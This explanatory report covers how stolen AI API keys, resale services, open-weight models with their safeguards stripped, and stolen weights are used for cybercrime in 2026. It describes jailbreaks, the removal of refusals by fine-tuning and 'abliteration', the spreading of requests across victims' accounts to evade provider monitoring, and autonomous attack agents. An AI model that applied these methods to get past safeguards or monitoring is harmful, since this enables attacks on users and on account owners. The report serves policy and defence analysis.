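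The 40 to 60 per cent range came from one shop, while 97 per cent was the largest discount Google's researchers found anywhere, so these numbers don't show that prices fell from half the list price to almost nothing. Specialisation is better evidence of growth. Sysdig had already seen thieves put several hacked accounts behind one server in 2024, and by late 2026 there were mixers with subscription plans. Muncaster reports that Google now expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking.

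### Who pays for a $60 subscription

One mixer offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. According to Sugue, it left a single victim with almost $1 million in model costs. To pay a $1 million bill from its own revenue, the seller would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions (1,000,000 divided by 60), before any other costs.

Theft makes such a business possible. In a hypothetical case, a reseller has 1,000 customers who each pay $60 a month and use models that would cost $500 at list price. The reseller takes in $60,000 a month. Its customers' use would cost it $500,000 at list price, but $25,000 if it bought stolen access at 5 per cent of face value.

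| Each month | Paying list price | Buying stolen access |
|---|---|---|
| Income from customers | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of the models to the reseller | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Result for the reseller | Loss of $440,000 | Profit of $35,000 |
| Charged to victims | $0 | $500,000 |

The reseller makes a profit as long as stolen access costs it less than 12 per cent of list price. The victims lose more than eight dollars for every dollar that customers pay. Because the reseller does not bear that loss, it has no reason to limit heavy users and can call the plan unlimited.

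A low price alone is weak evidence of theft. Nobody outside the service knows how heavily its customers use it. If the average customer used only $40 worth of AI a month, the service could charge $60 and make a profit without stealing anything. A reseller could also buy a flat-rate subscription for $200 and share it among five people at $50 each, which would break the AI company's rules but wouldn't leave a victim with a large bill. Google's case against this mixer is stronger because its investigators found the company that received the charges.

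Buyers face some of the same risks as the customers of criminal chatbots. They may get a cheaper model than the one advertised, and the operator can read everything they send. Customer data can also leak, as it did earlier in 2026, when a breach exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 WormGPT users, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is far more than the few hundred customers visible at the services for which numbers were previously available, although some of the 19,000 may have registered without paying.

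### What ends the access, and how sellers respond

An owner who notices the theft can revoke the key, which disables it for everyone. The $60 mixer has admitted outages on its public channel, and Heaton reports that Google thinks these happen when victims revoke keys. Revoking a key ends the owner's losses, but the mixer's customers regain access once it has more keys.

龙 reports that some sellers of individual accounts guarantee access and replace a login for free if the AI company bans it. The guarantee costs the seller little while stolen logins are plentiful. It also makes a ban a weaker punishment, because the buyer loses only some time and the seller loses a login that someone else paid for.

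Revoking the leaked key may not remove the thief, because someone who controls a cloud account can create more keys and accounts inside it. Sugue describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. Heaton describes another who disguised a hidden account as an internal billing tool. In such cases, the owner has to find everything the intruder added.

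A hard spending cap or a prepaid balance limits the owner's loss even if nobody notices the theft. A billing alert warns the owner about a large bill but does not stop it from growing. In the Stony Brook experiment, the thieves emptied the OpenAI balance and could spend no more.

Spending caps also make the reseller's work harder. The hypothetical reseller needs $500,000 worth of model use a month. Five victims are enough if each one's bill reaches $100,000 before anyone acts, but the reseller needs 500 if every victim has a $1,000 cap. Finding and testing keys is largely automatic, so 500 victims would not take a hundred times as much work as five, but the reseller would have to find another 500 every month.

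Many companies will not want a low cap, because hitting it stops their own products from working. They can instead limit what each key is allowed to do. All the AI keys that thieves drained in the Stony Brook experiment had unrestricted permissions, and nobody drained a restricted key. "Unrestricted" here refers to which parts of an account a key can reach, not to weaker safeguards on the model.

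Thieves have an advantage, perhaps a temporary one, when a company has just introduced AI. Hultquist points out that such a company expects its usage to jump, so it can mistake a thief's requests for signs of a successful launch.

### What people do with stolen access

Some buyers probably just want cheap AI. A subscription to a mixer doesn't show what its owner intends to do, and the thefts from company accounts include petty misuse, such as getting a shop's support chatbot to write code. But several decoys in 2026 caught attackers using other people's models to break into computers.

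Symantec, another security firm, set up a server that looked like an unprotected AI service. The server received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026). Most came from people or bots looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. But one group sent complete instructions for an attack agent, apparently believing that a real model would carry them out. The agent was to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

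The decoy had no real model to run the agent, so the instructions show what the group intended but not how well the agent would have worked. The plan combined LLMjacking and cryptojacking, and the victim of the LLMjacking would pay for the AI used in the cryptojacking.

Amazon found a similar arrangement among users of ARTEX. A developer released ARTEX in July 2026 as an open-source tool for authorised security testing. It turns a goal in plain language into commands that AI agents carry out, but it has no model of its own, so users must connect it to one. Heaton reports that ARTEX agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy AI services between 3 October and 5 November, and that these requests included the agents' notes on the attacks they were making. The largest campaign stole AI keys and used them to run the agents that were looking for more. The agents graded each key by whether it worked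 and what it could reach, and put a low value on any that had been public for more than 30 days.

Decoys that pose as AI services will mostly attract people who want AI services, so the largest campaign Amazon found may not be typical of how ARTEX is used. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, the same day as Amazon's findings, covers a wider set of attacks. Criminals had been using the tool since at least August. They stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and in some intrusions they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies stayed in circulation, and researchers found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet in early November.

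The FBI found that attackers' copies of ARTEX could connect to Claude and GPT but mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. According to the bureau, attackers used these models because they are capable and cheap, and show no obvious guardrails when the user presents the work as security testing. This suggests that such attacks may not depend on stolen access to the strongest American models. For much of this work, a cheaper model that doesn't refuse seems to be good enough. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described ARTEX as an example of a broader shift to automated attacks ("super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI in both documents).

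Criminals can also buy a tool designed to run on stolen keys. The security firm Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller advertising MONST3R-AI, an autonomous hacking tool. According to Pogorelec, the buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets. The seller therefore doesn't have to run or pay for a model. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but these figures come from the tool's own dashboard and Bitsight could not verify them. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of its findings were correct. This is plausible because a buyer using stolen keys doesn't pay for the failed attempts.

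### Why a stolen key does not remove the safeguards

A thief using a stolen key appears to be its owner. The thief's requests go to the same model and through the same filters as the owner's, so they face the same safeguards.

Symantec's decoy provides direct evidence that stolen access does not remove a model's refusals. The attackers expected to use somebody else's model, yet their instructions included a jailbreak for commercial models, which presented the theft of passwords and keys as routine programming. A stolen key cannot bypass a model's safety training, although Pogorelec writes that MONST3R-AI "sidesteps the provider's safety training". The buyer avoids the bill and the ban, which fall on the key's owner, but still needs a request that the model will accept.

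Monitoring is easier to weaken than refusals. An AI company judges a suspicious request partly by who sent it. If a request for help finding flaws in a server comes from a bank's account, it could easily be from the bank's own security staff. A mixer can also spread one customer's requests over many victims' accounts, so that no single account shows the whole plan. If the police later ask who sent a request, the company's records lead first to the victim.

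An ordinary stolen key gives a group planning an attack with a biological weapon anonymity and a way around customer checks, but not access to answers that the developer blocks for everyone. The group could also use it to try more jailbreaks without losing an account of its own, though each attempt would still pass through the developer's filters.

A vetted customer's login could be worth more to a skilled attacker than many ordinary ones. Under trusted access, developers give approved users abilities that they withhold from the public, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1. A thief with a Mythos login might get help with an attack that Fable would block.

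The cases from autumn 2026 involve ordinary commercial access, so they do not show how often thieves reach vetted accounts. But a thief who stole a vetted account's key might soon discover that it opened a restricted model, because the agents that Amazon watched already graded keys by what each one could reach.

### Relay services and the law

Some resellers serve people whom the AI companies won't accept as customers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in some places, including mainland China. Someone there can use Claude through a relay, a service that sends requests from accounts in a country where Anthropic does business. A relay looks much like a mixer to the customer. Whether its operator is committing a crime depends mainly on where the access comes from.

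| Source of the relay's access | Who bears the cost | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys, logins or cloud accounts | The account's owner | A crime in most countries, as unauthorised access or fraud |
| Accounts opened with stolen payment cards | The cardholder, bank or AI company | A crime in most countries, as fraud |
| Accounts that the operator pays for and resells without permission | The relay's customers | Usually a breach of the AI company's terms, which lets it close the accounts |
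| An open-weight model on the operator's own servers | The relay's customers | Usually lawful if the model's licence allows it, but fraudulent if sold as a different model |

These categories are approximate, because laws differ between countries and one relay may mix several sources. In some places, lying about a customer's identity or location to open an account can be fraud as well as a breach of terms. Serving a particular customer can also be an offence under sanctions or export law, even when the operator has paid for all the access it resells.

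Customers often cannot tell which kind of relay they are buying from. Pogorelec describes a reseller that advertised both open-weight and commercial models for around ten cents per million tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage. For GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, it charged $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95 per cent less than the official price of $1.12. Anyone can run GLM on their own servers, so the reseller did not need to steal access to it, though the discount looks too large to come from efficient servers alone. A reseller cannot run its own copy of a closed model, so a price that low for one points to stolen keys, misused subscriptions or a cheaper model sold under a false name.

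Relays that pay for their accounts are harder to detect than thieves who use stolen keys. A victim of LLMjacking eventually sees an unexpected charge and has a strong reason to revoke the key. When a relay buys accounts and resells access to them, nobody gets an unexpected bill, so only the AI company is in a position to notice. It has to work out from the traffic that one paying customer is really several hundred people, some of them in countries it has chosen not to serve.

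## Downloadable models with their safeguards removed

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need a relay, a stolen key or an AI company's approval. They can run the model on a computer of their choice, and its developer sees none of their requests. Ordinary businesses choose open models for similar reasons. According to AISI, they can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on a version that nobody will change or withdraw.

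That permanence also helps criminals. OpenAI could shut down three criminal chatbots by retiring the models they ran on, but no developer can retire a model that other people have copied. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, criminals have no reason to install it.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, some of which teach it to decline certain requests. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds but removes little of its knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's abilities without removing them.

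Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it again on examples in which it complies with requests it was trained to refuse. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing used for the original training. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples, as an ordinary customer might, made it somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests.

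People can also remove a model's safeguards by editing its weights directly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that each one's refusals depended on a single simple pattern in its internal activity. Suppressing that pattern stopped most refusals and barely affected the model's other abilities. This kind of editing is now common and is known as "abliteration".

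Only one person has to remove a model's refusals. Others, including beginners who don't understand how it was done, can then download the altered copy. In 2023, for example, the seller of FreedomGPT could download an "uncensored" version of Llama 2.

An attacker often doesn't need an altered copy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Those tasks did not mention a crime, and a real attacker can also avoid mentioning one.

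Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent testers also met little resistance from recent Chinese models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

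### What it costs to run one

The main hardware requirement is enough memory to hold all the model's weights (also called parameters) while it runs. At 4 bits each, a trillion weights take about 500 gigabytes. A standard server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) has 640 gigabytes, enough for the weights and some working space. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can make the model slightly less accurate.

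| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits each | Eight-GPU servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 350 GB | 1 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 3 |

The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 320 billion parameters instead, but a model of either size would fit on one server. The figure for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

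A group can rent this hardware by the hour. In 2025 many cloud companies charged roughly $2 to $4 an hour for an 80-gigabyte GPU, or $16 to $32 an hour for a server with eight. Rents change with demand for chips, but even at twice those prices the server would cost at most about $1,500 a day.

Training such a model is far more expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion calculations a second, a realistic rate for training, the eight-GPU server that can run Kimi K2.5 would need about 57 years to train it. Renting enough GPUs to finish in a few months would cost $8 million to $16 million at the 2025 prices. That covers the final training run but not staff, data or failed experiments.

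Many tasks cost very little. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated company network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed Claude models it used. These estimates use the developers' prices for running the models on their servers, so running a private copy would cost a different amount.

A group that can wait needs even less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the most capable models within a year of their release. Newer models are more capable by then, so the group is still up to a year behind.

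### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding how much earlier a closed model reached the same test score. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general ability, found in May 2026 that the best open models released since January were four months behind on average. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly from around three months in October 2025.

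CAISI found larger gaps in general ability. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier and found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The choice of tests may explain much of this difference. Questions from public tests can get into a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model then scores higher than its ability warrants. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

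CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. The model scored 98.6 per cent on a set of public mathematics problems, compared with 100 per cent for GPT-5.5. On a private test that involved rewriting programs from one programming language to another, it scored 41.7 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. Private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will perform on an attacker's problem, because that problem won't have been published in advance either.

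AISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities on short tasks were comparable to those of models released four months earlier. On simulated networks the lag was up to seven months, but AISI trusts that comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI estimated that the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI tested the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored higher than any other open model.

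| Tester and date | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

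Positive Technologies and ITMO University give a wider range for cyber tasks, 5 to 13 months, according to Коммерсантъ.

A downloadable model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable if closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, from July, with the strongest US models. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the US models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The US models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

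But Kimi K3 did complete all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can make ten attempts, and doesn't mind setting off alarms in the other nine, may care more about the best result than the average.

A few weeks later, GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in at least one respect. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced in April with Claude Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 also completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other open model the firm has tested.

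None of these measurements shows how large the lag is in dangerous biology. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than US models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't show how useful they would be. GLM-5.2 came close to the best models on a test of graduate-level science, but such tests cover little of the practical laboratory skill that making a weapon requires.

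### What attackers can do with them

Epoch AI tested one of these models, GLM-5.3, on the Firefox browser rather than a practice network. When Firefox's makers fix a security flaw, they publish the corrected code before most users receive the update. Attackers can study the correction, work out the flaw, and use it against people who still have the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A person could have had files and saved passwords stolen just by visiting a malicious web page.

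Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing. Such work used to require an expert or special access to a frontier model. The researchers described the task as a security exercise. The model did not refuse it, and none of the companies hosting the model objected.

The $1,000 does not include the cost of getting the method to work. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the attack environment. It spent about as much on Chrome and failed to break in. A skilled group might get the method working for less, but a beginner with $1,000 and a copy of the model would probably not succeed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

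At least one group of professional hackers seems to have used an open-weight model in real intrusions. A China-linked espionage group that Google tracks as UNC6508 has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America since 2023. In September 2026, Google reported that the group was suspected of installing an open-weight model inside cloud accounts it had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*).

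As in LLMjacking, the victim of this arrangement pays, but the requests never reach OpenAI, Google or anyone else who might recognise an attack in them. Only the victim can notice the misuse, and a research institute that regularly runs heavy calculations may not find one more large job suspicious. A big download is also easier to hide there than on an office computer.

Attackers can also steal computing power through simpler break-ins. SiliconANGLE describes another attacker who found an exposed access token in April 2026 and used it to start powerful GPU servers at the victim's expense.

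Google only suspects UNC6508 of this, and the group had money and years of experience before it had AI. The FBI's findings on ARTEX are better evidence about ordinary crime, since attackers using that tool mostly chose Chinese models. According to Lawfare, open models speed up the work of expert attackers but cannot run a whole campaign on instruction alone. ARTEX has weakened the second claim, because its agents do much of the work between choosing a target and gaining control of it.

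### Building protection into the weights

Developers could try to make a published model's refusals harder to remove. One method, called TAR, simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model until the simulated attacks stop working. Its inventors, Tamirisa and colleagues, reported in 2024 that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

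O'Brien and colleagues cite two teams that later found TAR protected poorly against other fine-tuning attacks and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. Across the methods they reviewed, a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undid the protection.

*Deep Ignorance* tests a different approach, keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their training data. Some learned from the full collection, and others from a version without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

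The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched each document for words from a list of specialist terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of these and went straight into the training data. The program flagged the rest, and in the second stage a small language model identified which of them were about the unwanted subjects. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main collection. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

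The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about risky biology, and just as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier protections.

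That is a large improvement over a few hundred steps, but the attack still took little computing. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so the attack needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or roughly nine hours on one GPU. A well-funded group could train for far longer, though it would first have to collect enough specialist text. A larger model would take more computing to retrain, but it might also infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

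Filtering also didn't stop models from using the missing facts when the researchers put them into a request, as a search tool would. A second method, circuit breaking, helped with this by scrambling the model's internal activity when a dangerous subject came up. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

In October 2026 Moonshot applied a similar idea to a much larger commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data and exercises from the model's training. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the restrictions. It failed twice as often as that version, but still did better than its predecessor.

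The effect may have been modest partly because hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. Understanding how a program works goes some way towards understanding how to break it, whereas a model can be good at chemistry without having read about a particular pathogen.

A second probable reason is that the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so filtering the later training could not remove what K3 had already learned. Moonshot's published scores also don't measure how quickly someone with the weights could train the missing skill back in, which *Deep Ignorance* measured for biology.

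OpenAI had tested for that before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how they tried to make the larger model dangerous by training it on biology tasks relevant to weapons, with access to a web browser, and on hacking competitions. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High danger level in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than some existing open models, but did not add much to what open models could already do. OpenAI treated these results as one reason to publish the weights.

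The developer can use such a test to estimate, before the decision becomes irreversible, what a capable attacker would end up with, but the test does not protect the model. CAISI answered an easier question in its tests of GLM-5.2, because it left the model's trained refusals in place and did no hostile training.

### The case for and against restricting release

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add to what people could already do without them. Publishing a model that gives harmful instructions adds little risk if a search engine already gives the same ones. Kapoor and colleagues also consider how well existing defences would work. An AI-written phishing email, for example, still has to get through the same spam filter as any other. They found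 that most of the research they reviewed on misuse had not measured marginal risk.

Open models also have benefits that closed ones can't fully provide. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, and competition from free models keeps prices down. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese open-weight models.

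Defenders also use downloadable models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Moonshot says that such models could let more organisations afford to look for flaws in old software that few people maintain. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but accept that its abilities can help people secure their systems.

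Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because hospitals can't adapt within a week as ransomware gangs can. The Firefox experiment partly supports him. Firefox releases an update every week, much more often than most organisations replace their software, but the model produced its attacks in under two days.

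Much of the disagreement is about what an open model should be compared with. Suppose a closed model can already write a certain kind of exploit, and a company publishes an open model that does it equally well. Compared with the closed model, the open model's marginal risk looks like zero. But criminals can use the closed model only through its filters, and the company that runs it monitors them and can ban them. The open model has neither restriction. A fair comparison would be with what attackers actually get from closed models through jailbreaks and stolen accounts, and nobody has measured that well.

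Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can also miss how risk accumulates. Each new open model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and so look harmless by comparison, but after ten such releases criminals may have an ability that nobody would have agreed to release all at once.

Critics also stress that release is irreversible. A developer who discovers a danger after publishing a model cannot recall the copies, whereas one who waits three months and finds no danger has lost only three months. This is a good argument for waiting if the developer uses the time to test the model or help others prepare, but a weaker one if nobody uses the time or if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model anyway.

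### Options short of a ban

Most proposals therefore set conditions on release. The simplest is to test the model first. The gpt-oss tests suggest that testers should measure what a model does without its refusals if attackers can remove them. This makes testing more expensive and requires skills that a small developer may not have.

A developer can also release a model in stages, offering it on its own servers before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3, which it announced in August. It gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate the model, then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models that are best at hacking.

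Two weeks is enough time to find out that a model is dangerous, but not to repair much of the software it could be used to attack. Starting in April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group of trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and get users to install it.

Developers can also set a capability threshold in advance and promise not to publish the weights of any model above it. Moonshot has adopted a loose version, saying it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises whenever anyone builds a model that is better at hacking, including a closed one with strong safeguards. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, would not rise, so it would eventually stop a developer from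 publishing its best models. Companies that depend on open releases may therefore be reluctant to accept one.

All of these measures depend on the developer's cooperation, and most leading open models come from China. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models and treats this as a threat to US national security. An American law against publishing dangerous weights would bind OpenAI and Google but not Z.ai or Moonshot, so criminals could still download the Chinese models.

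American rules don't yet seem to cover open models much. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed frontier models for cyber risk before release, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet include open ones. US export law also exempts published models.

Chinese developers and officials have their own reasons for caution, since attackers can use a published model against Chinese companies as easily as American ones. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's filtering were both modest, but no American law required either. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft mentions the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems. The effect of the final rules will depend largely on whether they apply to general-purpose models. GLM-5.3 can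 find and exploit software flaws, but Z.ai publishes it as a model for programming and many other kinds of work.

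## Stealing or copying a closed model

A developer that never publishes a model's weights still keeps copies of them on its servers, and someone could steal one. A rival without access to the weights can also copy some of what the model has learned by training another model on its answers.

### What a thief of weights gains

A thief who has the weights can remove the model's refusals and, unlike someone using a stolen key, can't be monitored or cut off. The thief also avoids the cost of training, as Sella Nevo, who directs a centre on emerging threats at the American research organisation RAND, explained in a 2024 interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

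Nevo cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. A thief still needs hardware, some knowledge of machine learning and perhaps details of the model's design, but Nevo considers these small obstacles compared with training a model.

Outsiders who gain access to a model but not its weights are in a weaker position than those who steal the weights. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies. The group could send requests to the model, but only while Anthropic's servers accepted them.

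### Who could steal them

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to attack a company that holds weights, including tricking or bribing employees, tampering with a supplier's software and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used most of these methods against other targets. A company usually has to defend against all of them, because one weakness can compromise its security.

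The researchers sort attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and define matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3, for example, should be able to stop attackers up to OC3.

| Attacker class | Roughly equivalent to | Examples | Level needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
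| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

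Criminals and terrorists therefore mostly belong in the first three classes. That rules out few methods, since Nevo and colleagues judge that about eight to twelve of the 38 are likely to be feasible only for states.

RAND asked experts to score how feasible each method would be against an average technology company with ordinary security, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Tricking employees scored 5 for OC3 attackers and 4 for a lone professional. Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw scored 4 for OC3 attackers, 2 for a lone professional and 1 for an amateur. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score does not mean the attacker would probably get all of them.

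The scores for software flaws are probably out of date, because the experts gave them in 2024, before models such as GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. With such a model, a lone professional may now be able to do what then required a team. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software first, but that does little to stop an employee from taking a bribe.

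### How well the developers protect their weights

Google DeepMind has claimed SL2 security, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post from August 2025. OpenAI had not said which attackers it could stop, so the post could only guess that it was slightly above SL2. Anthropic's standard excluded threats from employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. The post objects that the exclusion probably covers many people, and that an outsider who hacks one of them gains the same access.

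In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies broadly at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. That is also an outsider's estimate, and a company whose security standard leaves out some insiders doesn't clearly meet SL3. Anthropic has adopted some measures associated with SL4. Its February 2026 risk report describes limits on how fast data can leave its network and a system that lets only approved programs run. Under RAND's SL4, hardware would enforce the data limits, whereas Anthropic enforces them through the network.

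Even SL3 leaves the weights exposed to states. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install.

The most dangerous model for a company to lose to theft may be one it doesn't sell, such as a helpful-only version or the deliberately dangerous model that OpenAI trained before releasing gpt-oss. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore proposes that companies protect such internal models more strongly than the ones they sell.

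### Why the speed of the connection matters

A thief who reaches the right server still has to move a very large file out before anyone notices. Sending one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and just over nine days at 10 megabits per second.

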